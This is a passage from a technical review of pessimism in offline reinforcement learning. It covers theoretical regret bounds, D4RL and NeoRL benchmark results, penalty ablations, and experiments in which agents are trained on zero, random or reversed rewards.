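If the penalty is always at least as large as the estimation error, no estimate is too high and the first term cannot be positive. That leaves only the intrinsic uncertainty, which Jin and colleagues prove is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's route. In the underpass example, the penalties added up to 0.30 on the streets and 0.55 in the underpass, so the robot's loss is at most 0.60 if the streets are best and at most 1.10 if the underpass is best. The second bound guarantees nothing when the largest reward is 1. The robot can't tell which bound applies, because it doesn't know which route is best.

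Records from other routes don't affect this bound, so the robot can outperform the operators. If they mostly drove bad routes but drove the best one often enough, the guarantee is as good as if they had driven only the best one that many times.

Jin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, there is an environment and a dataset where the expected loss is at least a constant times the same sum of uncertainties along the best route. They conclude that pessimism is optimal apart from a factor that depends on the number of features, the length of the task and a logarithm. With 50 features and 20 steps, that factor is 1,000 times the square root of a logarithm, so the result does not rule out an algorithm that is much less cautious and still safe.

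### Expert logs and broad logs

The best policy's coefficient, C*, also describes what kind of log the agent has. It equals 1 if the log comes from an expert who always acts optimally, and it grows as other behaviour takes up more of the data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) ask in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* whether one pessimistic algorithm can do as well as possible on every kind of log without knowing C*.

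Greedy choice can fail even when the log is close to expert data. For any log size of at least 500 records, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies at least 91 percent of the data and the greedy agent still loses almost 0.3 on average. A lower-bound rule reduces the loss to the order of √(C*/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of records.

If the best arm accounts for more than half the log, it's better to ignore the rewards and pick the arm the operators chose most often. If the best arm makes up two thirds of 1,000 records, the average loss from this rule is below 10⁻²⁵, compared with about 0.04 for √(C*/N). The rule becomes unreliable when the best arm's share falls below half. A very large penalty makes the pessimistic rule pick the most common arm too, and a very small penalty makes it greedy. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting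 is optimal for both C* = 1.5 and C* = 6.

Pessimism does better when the agent faces several situations, each with its own best action. With S situations, the loss is of the order of

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N

and no algorithm can improve on this by more than constants and logarithms. Take 100 situations and a million records. The formula gives 0.0001 for a pure expert log, 0.0011 if C* is 1.01, and about 0.01 if C* is 2. With a pure expert log, the agent can go wrong only in situations that the log happens to miss, which is why the loss falls as 1/N. With a broader log, it also has to work out which actions were good, and the loss falls only as 1/√N.

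For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove similar rates at both ends of the range of C*, but their upper and lower bounds don't match when C* is slightly above 1. They conjecture that pessimism is optimal there too. The guarantee is thus strongest when the operators were already nearly optimal, which is also when the robot has least to gain by departing from what they did.

### When optimism does just as well

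These results all measure pessimism by how well the log covers a good policy. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, drop that condition and reach a different verdict. They fix the number of times each arm appears in the data and allow any arm to be the best. They then study rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

average reward + α/√(number of pulls)

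In this formula, a negative α makes the agent pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic. Xiao and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is as small as any algorithm can achieve, up to constant and logarithmic factors, for every α in a range that includes the usual upper and lower confidence bounds.

Suppose arm 1 has a mean of 0.50 and 10,000 pulls, while arm 2 has only four pulls. With Hoeffding margins, a pessimist picks arm 1 and an optimist picks arm 2, whatever rewards arm 2's four pulls gave. The pessimist loses 0.30 if arm 2's mean is 0.80, and the optimist loses 0.30 if it is 0.20. For rewards of 0 or 1, a greedy agent loses only about 0.03 on average in either case, because four pulls are usually enough to tell 0.80 or 0.20 from 0.50. So rules with the same formal status can differ tenfold on a given problem. The constants in the bounds are also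 large. For two arms with at least 10,000 pulls each, the proven upper bound on regret is still about 0.2.

The three rules do well on different data:

| Rule | Data on which it does well |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | The log has many pulls of at least one good arm |
| Optimistic | The log has many pulls of every arm worse than some good arm |
| Greedy | The log has many pulls of some good arm and of every arm worse than it |

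Xiao and colleagues confirmed the first two patterns in simulations with 100 arms. Pessimism did better when the logged pulls were concentrated on the best or the tenth-best arm, with few pulls of the others. Optimism did better when the log had very few pulls of the best arm, or of the ten best, and the remaining pulls were spread evenly over the other arms. For example, an optimistic robot would do well if its log came from operators who had tested every bad route thoroughly and the good ones hardly at all.

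Such logs are unusual if chance decides which arms get data. Suppose m of k arms have unlimited data, the rest have one pull each, and every choice of the m arms is equally likely. Pessimism then has a better bound than optimism unless the well-tested arms are exactly the m worst. With two arms, one of them well tested, pessimism has the better bound half the time. With ten arms, five of them well tested, it has the better bound in 251 of the 252 possible cases. These counts compare upper bounds, not actual losses, but in simulations the share of problems on which pessimism was the best of the three rules also approached 100 percent as the number of arms grew. The odds for pessimism should be better still if skilled operators produced the log, because they mostly record good actions, and worse if the log records failed experiments.

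Xiao and colleagues prove that no algorithm is best on every problem, even with two arms. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is many times that of some other algorithm with near-optimal worst-case regret, and this ratio grows without limit as the data increase. But both regrets can be negligible. With 100 pulls of each arm, the proof uses a problem where one arm is worth 1 and the other 0, and the greedy rule picks the worse arm in fewer than one dataset in a trillion. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every algorithm has a serious weakness.

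Pessimism does have an advantage when we measure regret relative to the problem's difficulty. Xiao and colleagues divide an algorithm's regret by the error a good estimator would make in predicting the best arm's value, even if it knew which arm was best. With noise of standard deviation 1, that error is roughly 0.01 after 10,000 pulls and 0.5 after four. In the example above, an optimist who wrongly picks arm 2 and a pessimist who wrongly picks arm 1 both lose 0.30. The optimist's ratio is 30 because the best arm had 10,000 pulls, while the pessimist's is 0.6 because the best arm had only four. For pessimism, this ratio is never more than a constant times the square root of a logarithm of the sample size, while for greedy and optimistic rules it can be arbitrarily larger.

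This criterion justifies pessimism by giving little weight to losses from overcaution. Missing an opportunity hardly counts if the log contained little evidence of it, even when the agent misses it on every turn for years. An owner who cares about that loss has no reason to accept the weighting.

### A regret that more data cannot remove

As the earlier choice between two arms showed, an agent can limit its regret by randomising. In the case that Jiang and Xie illustrate, both arms have the same worst-case regret, and choosing between them with equal probability halves it. For example, if the data put arm 1's mean between 0.4 and 0.6 and arm 2's between 0.2 and 0.8, randomising reduces the worst-case regret from 0.4 to 0.2. With 100 times as much data, both intervals would be a tenth as wide, and if they were still centred on 0.5, the worst-case regret from randomising would be 0.02.

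Doubt about the objective can produce the same kind of choice without the improvement. Suppose the robot can cross the lawn or drive past the playground, and the residents want it to avoid one of the two. Two reward functions fit everything the robot has seen equally well. The first gives 1 for the lawn route and 0 for the playground route, and the second gives the reverse. If the robot takes the lawn route with probability p, its regret is 1 − p under the first function and p under the second. The worst-case regret is lowest, at 1/2, when the robot chooses evenly at random, and rises to 1 if it always takes the same route.

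Every record is equally likely under both reward functions, so a robot that starts out 90 percent sure of the first function stays 90 percent sure, however many trips are logged. When it takes the lawn route, its average loss is therefore still 0.1 and its worst-case loss is still 1. This is the smallest case of the result that Everitt and colleagues prove by pairing each reward function with its opposite.

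Coverage guarantees don't protect against this regret, because they measure loss in logged reward. In the earlier choice among three routes, the agent with only coverage pessimism crossed the lawn, even though it had no regret when the two routes in its log were compared by logged reward.

The robot can lower its worst-case expected regret below 1/2 by finding a compromise. For example, a third route worth 0.6 under both reward functions has a worst-case regret of 0.4, and it avoids a coin toss that would get the residents' wishes completely wrong half the time. The robot can also gather evidence that is more likely under one reward function than under the other. If a resident gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whichever function is true, a robot that follows the answer has a worst-case expected regret of 0.1. Following the majority of three independent answers lowers this to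 0.028.

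## What too much pessimism costs on offline benchmarks

The bounds in these theorems are often far larger than the losses an agent suffers, so they give little idea of how much reward caution would lose on a particular task. Benchmarks measure this directly. Researchers train a policy on a fixed dataset, run it in the simulator that produced the data and record the reward it earns. Suri and Shkurti already raised the worry about overcaution in such tests in *On Overconservatism in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they asked when underestimating values stops an agent from learning meaningful behaviour.

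The simulator in these benchmarks scores each policy with the same reward function that labelled the data. The benchmarks therefore evaluate coverage pessimism but can't show whether objective pessimism helps.

### What D4RL and NeoRL measure

*D4RL* (2020) introduced a collection of datasets from simulated control tasks. In its most widely used part, three simulated bodies called halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d have to run forward for up to 1,000 steps. To make tasks comparable, D4RL converts each policy's return into a score:

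100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100. For halfcheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the returns for these two policies as −280 and 12,135, so one point equals about 124 units of return. Some policies score around 120 because the experts are not perfect.

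Each body comes with several datasets. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how D4RL's designers made them:

- Random: a million steps from a policy that acts at random.
- Medium: a million steps from a policy whose training stopped early.
- Medium-replay: everything a learner tried on its way to the medium level, which is 100,000 to 200,000 steps.
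- Medium-expert: two million steps, half from the medium policy and half from an expert.

The datasets differ in quality (how well the recorded behaviour scores) and breadth (how varied it is). Medium-replay is broad because it records a learner making many kinds of mistakes, while medium is narrow because it records a single policy doing much the same thing throughout.

Two other parts of D4RL are harder. In Adroit, a simulated robot with 28 joints spins a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail, and some datasets hold only 5,000 to 10,000 steps of human demonstrations. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. A route planner steered the robot during data collection, so most of the data lie in narrow corridors.

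*NeoRL* (2021) notes that real operators collect little data and act conservatively to keep their systems safe. So it uses the same three locomotion tasks with datasets from low-, medium- and high-scoring policies whose actions vary less than those of D4RL's policies. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) describes the resulting data as narrow and limited, which makes it hard for offline methods to learn from.

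### Averaging over plausible worlds

Ni and colleagues used both benchmarks to test whether an offline agent needs any pessimism. Their algorithm, NEUBAY ("neutral Bayesian"), gives each plausible model of the world a probability and maximises the average return across them, instead of the return in the worst one.

Their slot-machine example shows why this can help. The log covers only an arm that pays off half the time, and every payout rate for the unseen arm, from 0 to 100 percent, is assumed to be equally likely. An agent that must pick one arm for all 100 turns has an expected score of 50 points with either arm. If the agent instead tries the unseen arm ten times and keeps that arm only if it pays off more than five times, the expected score is about 60. Averaging helps here because the agent can use its earlier results to decide whether to switch arms.

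In theory, averaging also requires less of the data. Each model has a ratio between its average squared error on the states and actions a policy visits and its average squared error on the logged data. A pessimistic agent's guarantee depends on the largest such ratio among the plausible models, while an averaging agent's depends on the ratio after each error is averaged over the models. Suppose one model, with a probability of 99 percent, has errors of 0.02 and 0.01, and another, with a probability of 1 percent, has errors of 0.5 and 0. The largest ratio is infinite, but the ratio of the averages is about 2.5. The unlikely model weakens the averaging agent's guarantee only slightly, provided the agent is right to consider it unlikely.

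For the running tasks, NEUBAY trains 128 neural networks to predict the next state and reward, keeps the best 100 and treats them as equally likely. It then trains a policy on simulated rollouts. Each rollout uses one network from start to finish, so its dynamics stay consistent and the policy can infer which network is generating it. The policy's memory covers the whole episode.

Without a penalty, the agent has to deal with overestimated values in some other way. An imagined trip of H steps gives the estimate

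r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ₋₁ + γᴴ × (estimated value of the state where the trip stops)

Overestimates usually enter through the last term, because the agent may never have trained its estimate for that state. At γ = 0.99, this term has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.08 after 256. MOPO, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, typically uses model rollouts of one to five steps, while NEUBAY often uses rollouts of 64 to 512.

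Prediction errors build up over long imagined rollouts, so NEUBAY ends a rollout when its networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the logged data. This limits how long a rollout runs but does not penalize unfamiliar actions. When Ni and colleagues ended rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement instead of the maximum, the average score on D4RL's running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The shorter rollouts led to value estimates far above what the policies earned.

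NEUBAY also keeps one ordinary safeguard, which is to train ten value estimates and use the lower of two chosen at random. Ni and colleagues classify this as a general remedy for overestimation, not as pessimism, but it still lowers values a little.

### Where averaging wins and where it trails

NEUBAY beat the previous best mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, though only 3 of these gains were statistically significant. Its average was below that of the best pessimistic method in all four groups of tasks.

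| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 35.2 (ReBRAC) |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

On D4RL's running tasks, NEUBAY still beat well-known cautious methods such as MOPO, which scored 70.3, and CQL, which scored 61.6. An agent can therefore remain competitive on these tasks without an explicit penalty, which earlier work had given little reason to expect.

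Ni and colleagues then sorted the datasets by quality and breadth. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate breadth, and 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. These results partly fit the slot-machine example, in which averaging helps most when the log contains little good behaviour. On walker2d-random, NEUBAY scored 34.1, against a previous best of 27.9.

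However, the count for low-quality data is generous. A method ranks among the best if a statistical test can't distinguish its mean from the highest one, which favours methods whose scores vary widely between runs. On hopper-random, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5 across six training runs, so it ties with a method that averaged 33.4 and hardly varied. Ni and colleagues also call its performance reasonable on 10 of the 11 datasets, although it scored 0 on three of them. Other methods did little better on one of those three, but the best scores on the other two were 11 and 24.

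NEUBAY does much worse than pessimistic methods on narrow data. On hopper-medium, it scored 54.2, while the best pessimistic method scored 110.8. On the two datasets from AntMaze's large maze, it scored 0 and 0.5, while LEQ scored about 60. The robot often stayed near the start or ran into nearby walls, because it received no useful signal until it first reached the goal. Ni and colleagues suggest that NEUBAY's models may represent uncertainty badly when the data are narrow. Averaging over 100 models doesn't help if they are all wrong about what the real world would do. Using fewer models lowered the average score on D4RL's running tasks, to 71.6 with 20 models and 65.9 with 5.

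On most running tasks, NEUBAY seems to benefit much more from long imagined trips than from trying things and adapting, which was the advantage with the slot machines. An agent that relied on adapting should do much worse without memory, but removing NEUBAY's memory lowered its average on D4RL's running tasks only from 80.1 to 75.8, and its NeoRL average rose from 64.7 to 66.8. The exceptions were hopper-medium-replay, which fell from 110.6 to 47.2, and the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY had some success, whose average fell from 43.2 to 1.3.

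### Putting the penalty back

Comparing NEUBAY with other algorithms mixes the effect of caution with many other differences. Ni and colleagues therefore added a penalty to NEUBAY itself and left everything else alone. The imagined reward became

reward − λ × (disagreement here / average disagreement on the logged data)

At λ = 1, the penalty for an action of average familiarity is one unit of reward. The halfcheetah expert earns about 12 units per step, so λ = 1 is a moderate penalty there and λ = 5 is a heavy one. The Adroit and AntMaze averages below leave out datasets where NEUBAY scored close to zero.

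| Penalty strength λ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL running (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| D4RL Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A strong penalty lowers scores a great deal, and on AntMaze even the weakest penalty does. The drop is largest with poor data. On halfcheetah-random, the score falls from 37.0 without a penalty to 1.2 at λ = 5, and on walker2d-random it falls from 34.1 to 0. With medium-expert data, the same penalty lowers scores by 5 to 13 points, because an agent that stays close to good behaviour still does well.

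The D4RL average stays roughly flat up to a mild penalty of λ = 0.2, largely because a gain on hopper-medium offsets a decline in the average of the other eleven datasets. The hopper-medium score rises from 54.2 without a penalty to 105.8 at λ = 0.2, then drops to 74.0 at λ = 1. The average of the other eleven falls from 82.5 without a penalty to 78.1 at λ = 0.2.

Caution also helped on datasets other than hopper-medium. The score on hopper-random rose from 24.5 to 48.2 at λ = 0.04, higher than any earlier method in the comparison, and the score on the human pen demonstrations rose from 20.8 to 35.9 at λ = 1. On NeoRL's low-quality walker data, where, going by the slot-machine example, a penalty should hurt, a penalty of 5 raised the score from 43.9 to 53.2. The breadth and quality of the data give an owner some idea of whether a penalty will help, but they don't settle it.

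The ablation also favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings for λ = 0 and kept them when they added the penalty. They point to a concurrent method, ADM-v2, that performs strongly with both a penalty and imagined trips as long as a full episode. Long trips helped it most when the penalty was strong. The table therefore shows how much a penalty hurts an algorithm built to work without one, which may be more than it hurts an algorithm built around it.

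Replacing caution with optimism is riskier than replacing it with averaging. According to Ni and colleagues, *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* found that an optimistic version of MOPO did well on halfcheetah-random but worse on D4RL's other tasks.

### Tuning without the answer sheet

All of these scores depend on how the methods were tuned. For each D4RL running dataset, Ni and colleagues tried five learning rates for the agent's memory and three mixtures of real and imagined data. They ran the resulting policies in the true environment and reported the best of the 15 combinations. The pessimistic methods they compared with were tuned in the same way, as is common in the field.

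A real offline user can't do this. The owner of the parcel robot would have to send 15 untested controllers into town to find out which one was safe. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained offline can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment, and that evaluating it from logged data only partly reduces this risk.

In the penalty ablation, no single λ gets the D4RL running average above 80.4. Choosing the best λ for each dataset after seeing the scores would raise it to 86.8, above VIPO's 83.6. Most of that gain comes from hopper-medium and hopper-random, which need different settings. Using λ = 0 for hopper-medium would give about half the best available score.

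Offline model selection means choosing among policies without running them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains a controller to keep buses evenly spaced by holding them at stops, uses a simple version. It trains policies with different settings and chooses among them by the average value that each policy's own critic (the network that estimates Q) predicts at the end of training.

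Picking the policy with the highest predicted value takes few resources, but the critic may be wrong in exactly the cases that matter. NEUBAY's failed runs with short imagined rollouts had very high predicted values and almost no real reward, so this method would have favoured them. It is also a poor way to choose the strength of a penalty, because a stronger penalty lowers the predicted value whether or not it improves the policy.

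Another check uses a separate model of the environment. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) builds one from the most similar records in the log and tries each setting in it, for an agent that will keep learning after deployment. Ni and colleagues suggest something similar for NEUBAY, which already has 100 models in which to test policies. But if those models share an error that led to a bad policy in training, that policy will also score well when tested in them. *NeoRL* recommends evaluating policies on extra datasets held out from training, and describes this as a great challenge for existing methods.

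If the owner can run a few real trials, the results can settle questions that can't be settled from the log. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an owner with several candidate policies and a fixed number of real interactions, each of which can be used to compare candidates or improve one of them. Using too few for comparison risks improving the wrong policy, while using all of them leaves none for improving the chosen one.

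### The shape of the penalty

Choosing λ is difficult partly because the same amount of caution can have very different effects depending on where it applies. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the structure of this caution matters more than its amount when an agent has to act in situations it did not train on.

The example is a two-jointed robot arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and then faces every other position. Turning the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best, so the problem has a rotational symmetry. If the penalties are the same in all four training positions, the learned values keep that symmetry. If the penalties differ, the network learns a dependence on position that is unrelated to the task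 and may carry it over to new positions.

Weltevrede and colleagues prove two results for infinitely wide neural networks that learn to reproduce pessimistic values. First, if those values respect the symmetry and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin, the policy is very likely to be optimal in the new situations, no matter how far the values are below the true ones. Second, in some problems, mildly pessimistic values that break the symmetry lead to optimal behaviour in training but bad behaviour in the new situations, while far more pessimistic values that respect the symmetry succeed in both.

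The tests on the robot arm used ordinary networks, and the highest possible return on that task is about 1. The amount of pessimism is the largest gap between a true value and its pessimistic version.

| Largest underestimate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return in new positions, symmetric pessimism | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Return in new positions, asymmetric pessimism | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

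With asymmetric pessimism of 10, the return in the training positions also fell, to 0.51, so the last figure reflects more than poor generalisation.

In offline learning, the penalties depend on the data, and logs are rarely symmetric. The parcel robot's operators may have turned left at one junction and right at an identical one across town out of habit. A coverage penalty then treats the two junctions differently for no good reason. One remedy is to build the symmetry into training. With expert data from a single arm position, IQL scored 0.49 in new positions. Adding rotated copies of the data raised the score to 0.94, and a training term that required the same output for original and rotated inputs raised it to 0.98. With poor data, the corresponding scores were 0.32, 0.61 and 0.85.

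These experiments are consistent with the penalty ablation because D4RL tests an agent in the environment that produced its data, while Weltevrede and colleagues test it in new ones. Their remedy requires the designer to know the symmetry in advance, and they tried it on one task with two algorithms. Still, their results show that a low score under heavy pessimism may come from an uneven penalty, in which case reducing λ doesn't address the cause.

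### Caution that varies by state

A single level of caution can be too high for states that a log covers well and too low for states it covers badly. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) adjusts the level for each state. The method builds on IQL, where a setting called τ determines how close a state's estimated value comes to that of the best logged actions. A lower τ gives a lower, more cautious estimate. UNIQ lowers τ where several value networks disagree and raises it where they agree, judging the amount of disagreement relative to the networks' usual prediction errors on held-out data.

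On nine D4RL running datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 and IQL averaged 81.6. UNIQ beat IQL on every dataset, by 0.1 to 8.1 points, but its average was lower than the 92.9 of EDAC, a pessimistic method that uses many value networks. UNIQ needs about a tenth as much memory as EDAC.

UNIQ's gain over IQL depends on its hopper-medium-replay score, which differed widely between two tests. In the main comparison, UNIQ averaged 101.6 over three training runs, but in a separate test of its components, a single run scored 59.3. If that run was one of the three, the other two must have averaged about 123, far above any other score on that dataset, so Upadhyay probably scored the runs differently in the two tests. Replacing 101.6 with 59.3 would lower UNIQ's overall average to 80.5, below IQL's.

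UNIQ still needs tuning, even though it adapts to the state. It has a second penalty whose strength is the same in every state, and that strength must be set separately for each task. At a strength of 1, UNIQ scored 77.4 on walker2d-medium but only 13.7 on hopper-medium-replay.

Another approach changes what the agent stays close to. Suppose half the operators steered left around a bollard and half steered right. A policy that stays close to the average logged action drives into the bollard, which nobody did. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, avoid this by giving more weight to logged actions near the policy's current choice:

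weight = 1 / (squared distance from the current choice + a small constant)

If left is −1, right is +1 and the policy currently favours 0.5, the right-hand action gets about 90 percent of the weight. The method then discards actions with little weight and pulls the policy towards a weighted median of the rest, which here is the right-hand action.

This method scored highest of six methods on 5 of 9 D4RL datasets. Its average was 90.3, compared with 75.3 for TD3+BC, which pulls the policy towards the action the operator took. The largest improvement was on hopper-medium-replay, a mixture of many behaviours, where the score rose from 60.9 to 102.1. But PRDC, an earlier method that also favours nearby logged actions, averaged 90.1, so most of the benefit comes from not averaging conflicting actions, and little from the new weighting.

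Simple caution remains hard to beat when data are scarce. NeoRL2, a newer benchmark, has tasks modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with delays and outside disturbances. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports that a method that adjusts its own constraint achieved the best result on 4 of NeoRL2's 7 datasets. TD3+BC was the strongest of the older methods. Adding caution can still help, too. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a deliberately pessimistic auxiliary policy improved several existing offline methods.

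### When a fall is only a low score

When the simulated hopper or walker falls, the episode ends and the next one starts with an undamaged body. The policy therefore loses only the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps.

Suppose a careful policy scores 80 in every episode, while a bold one scores 100 in nine episodes out of ten and falls at once in the tenth, scoring 0. The bold policy averages 90, so it scores 10 points higher on the benchmark. On a real machine, the careful policy is better if each fall does more than 100 points' worth of damage. The benchmark measures the value lost through caution but leaves out most of the harm caution prevents, so its scores can't show that a policy is overcautious in the sense used here.

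The same applies to the penalty ablation. A drop in the average from 80.1 to 57.4 is a large loss of reward, but Ni and colleagues do not report how often the policies fell at each penalty strength. They advise using NEUBAY where an agent can safely adapt after deployment, and considering whether to restore the penalty where safety is critical. An agent that learns by trial and error can recover from choosing a bad slot-machine arm, but not from crossing a bridge that collapses and destroys it.

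A better test would measure harm separately from reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) does this for SOOPER, an algorithm that must keep a safety cost below a limit while it learns. In a simulated task where a cart swings a pole upright, more pessimism made the agent stay within the limit more reliably and reduced reward only slightly. The researchers also tried SOOPER on a real race car, starting from a policy trained offline with penalties for model uncertainty in both reward and safety cost. The car learned to drive near-optimally and stayed within the safety limit throughout. Because SOOPER keeps learning from new experience, these results do not show how much safety a purely offline agent would gain from the same penalties.

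## When staying near the data protects against a wrong reward

In the earlier choice among three routes, a robot with only coverage pessimism crossed the lawn because its log contained hundreds of crossings. Suppose instead that the operators knew the residents and always drove around the lawn. The reward function still counts only deliveries, but coverage pessimism now keeps the robot off the lawn because no logged trip crosses it. The robot benefits from the operators' knowledge of the residents, although nobody wrote that knowledge into the reward.

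Li, Misra, Kolobov and Cheng tested how far this protection extends in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with useless or misleading ones, trained ordinary offline algorithms on the altered data, and scored the resulting policies by the true reward.

### Zeros, random numbers and reversed rewards

The three wrong rewards were zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. The others were CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from recent steps and a target return.

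ATAC's scores on some of D4RL's running tasks show both successes and failures. Each is an average over ten training runs.

| Dataset | Copying the log | True reward | Zeros | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
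| halfcheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, the policy trained on reversed rewards did better at the task than the one trained on the true reward. It stayed upright for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 808 for the true-reward policy and 457 for the policy that produced the data.

Halfcheetah behaves differently because its episodes never end early. In halfcheetah-medium-expert, mediocre and expert runs are equally long, so an agent needs the reward to tell them apart. Every wrong reward there led to a worse score than copying. In halfcheetah-expert, all the recorded behaviour is good, and the reward made almost no difference.

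The results also varied by algorithm. The Decision Transformer scored nearly the same under every reward in most tests. CQL scored 81.4 on walker2d-medium with the true reward and 2.0 with zeros, but in the datasets with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues had also deleted the steps in which the walker fell. When they deleted those steps but kept the true reward, CQL scored 2.1, so the deletion alone was enough to cause the failure. ATAC still scored 86.4 in that test.

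Deleting the falls could also help. On hopper-random, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 30.5 with the reversed one, but the deletion raised the true-reward score to 18.8. The deletion therefore accounted for about half of the reversed reward's apparent advantage.

The second set of tests used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm manipulates objects. For each of 15 tasks, the dataset held 10 attempts by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with random noise added to its actions. In a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82 percent of attempts with the true reward and in 83 to 92 percent with the wrong rewards, while copying succeeded in 58 percent. In a drawer-opening task, copying succeeded in 88 percent, ATAC with the true reward in 72 percent, and ATAC with all-zero rewards in 35 percent.

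### Lava, a key and unfinished trips

Li and colleagues explain the successes with a small grid world in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. The log contains 100 identical trips to the key and 400 identical trips into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until time runs out.

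Copying the most common action leads into the lava, for a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty where data is scarce. It reached the key and earned 0.92 under the true reward and all three wrong ones.

It did so because the version used here assigns a very low value to any state where the log ends before the 20 steps are over. Suppose this value is −5, and ignore the smaller penalties for rarely logged actions. With zero rewards, the lava trip is worth −5 and the key trip 0. With reversed rewards, the agent gets 1 for touching the lava and then −5 for the missing steps, so the lava trip is worth about −4. The key trip is worth about −1, so the agent still heads for the key.

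The agent avoids the lava only because the recording stopped there. If the log had included every step of those trips through the lava, the −5 would not apply, and the reversed reward would lead the agent into the lava.

The hopper's falls play the same role as the lava. Longer runs in its logs tend to have higher scores, a pattern Li and colleagues call length bias. The scoring also helped their agents somewhat, because the hopper's true reward includes 1 point for every step it stays upright, and an agent can earn that part just by not falling.

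In Meta-World, a successful attempt ends in a state that the algorithm treats as lasting forever, while a failed attempt times out after 500 steps. An agent has to plan far ahead to use this difference, because a failed attempt can collect reward at every step until step 500. The tests used a discount factor of 0.998, so a low value 500 steps away still had a weight of 37 percent at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight would have been under 1 percent.

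### The theorem and its two conditions

The general result has two parts. The first concerns pessimism. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the log could never contain action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

maximise the return under the logged reward, subject to (expected discounted total of c) ≤ 0

although nobody gave it that constraint. A pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as possible under every reward function that agrees with the log inside the data, including functions that are very low outside it. One of these is the logged reward minus a large fine for each step outside the data. A policy can do well under that function only if it rarely leaves the data.

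This is the "survival instinct" of the paper's title. It applies to whole trips, which is different from choosing familiar actions one at a time, because a familiar action may lead to a place the log doesn't cover. That happened to the agent that ended up in the lava by copying familiar actions. The proof covers ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, including versions of MOReL and MOPO that learn the reward from data.

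The pessimism required can be extreme. In the proof, δ is how much a policy may violate the constraint. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the most general bound requires an algorithm to guard against rewards of about −20,000 per step outside the data, even though the logged rewards lie between −1 and 1.

The second condition is positive data bias. Take a set of reward functions that the log might contain, right or wrong. The data are positively biased for that set if, whichever of these functions the log contains, every policy π within δ of solving the constrained problem satisfies

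true value of the best policy − true value of π ≤ ε + (a term proportional to δ)

A smaller ε means a stronger bias. If the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data are positively biased, the learned policy loses at most ε in true value, plus an amount that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. The theorem also assumes that the data cover everything the truly best policy would do.

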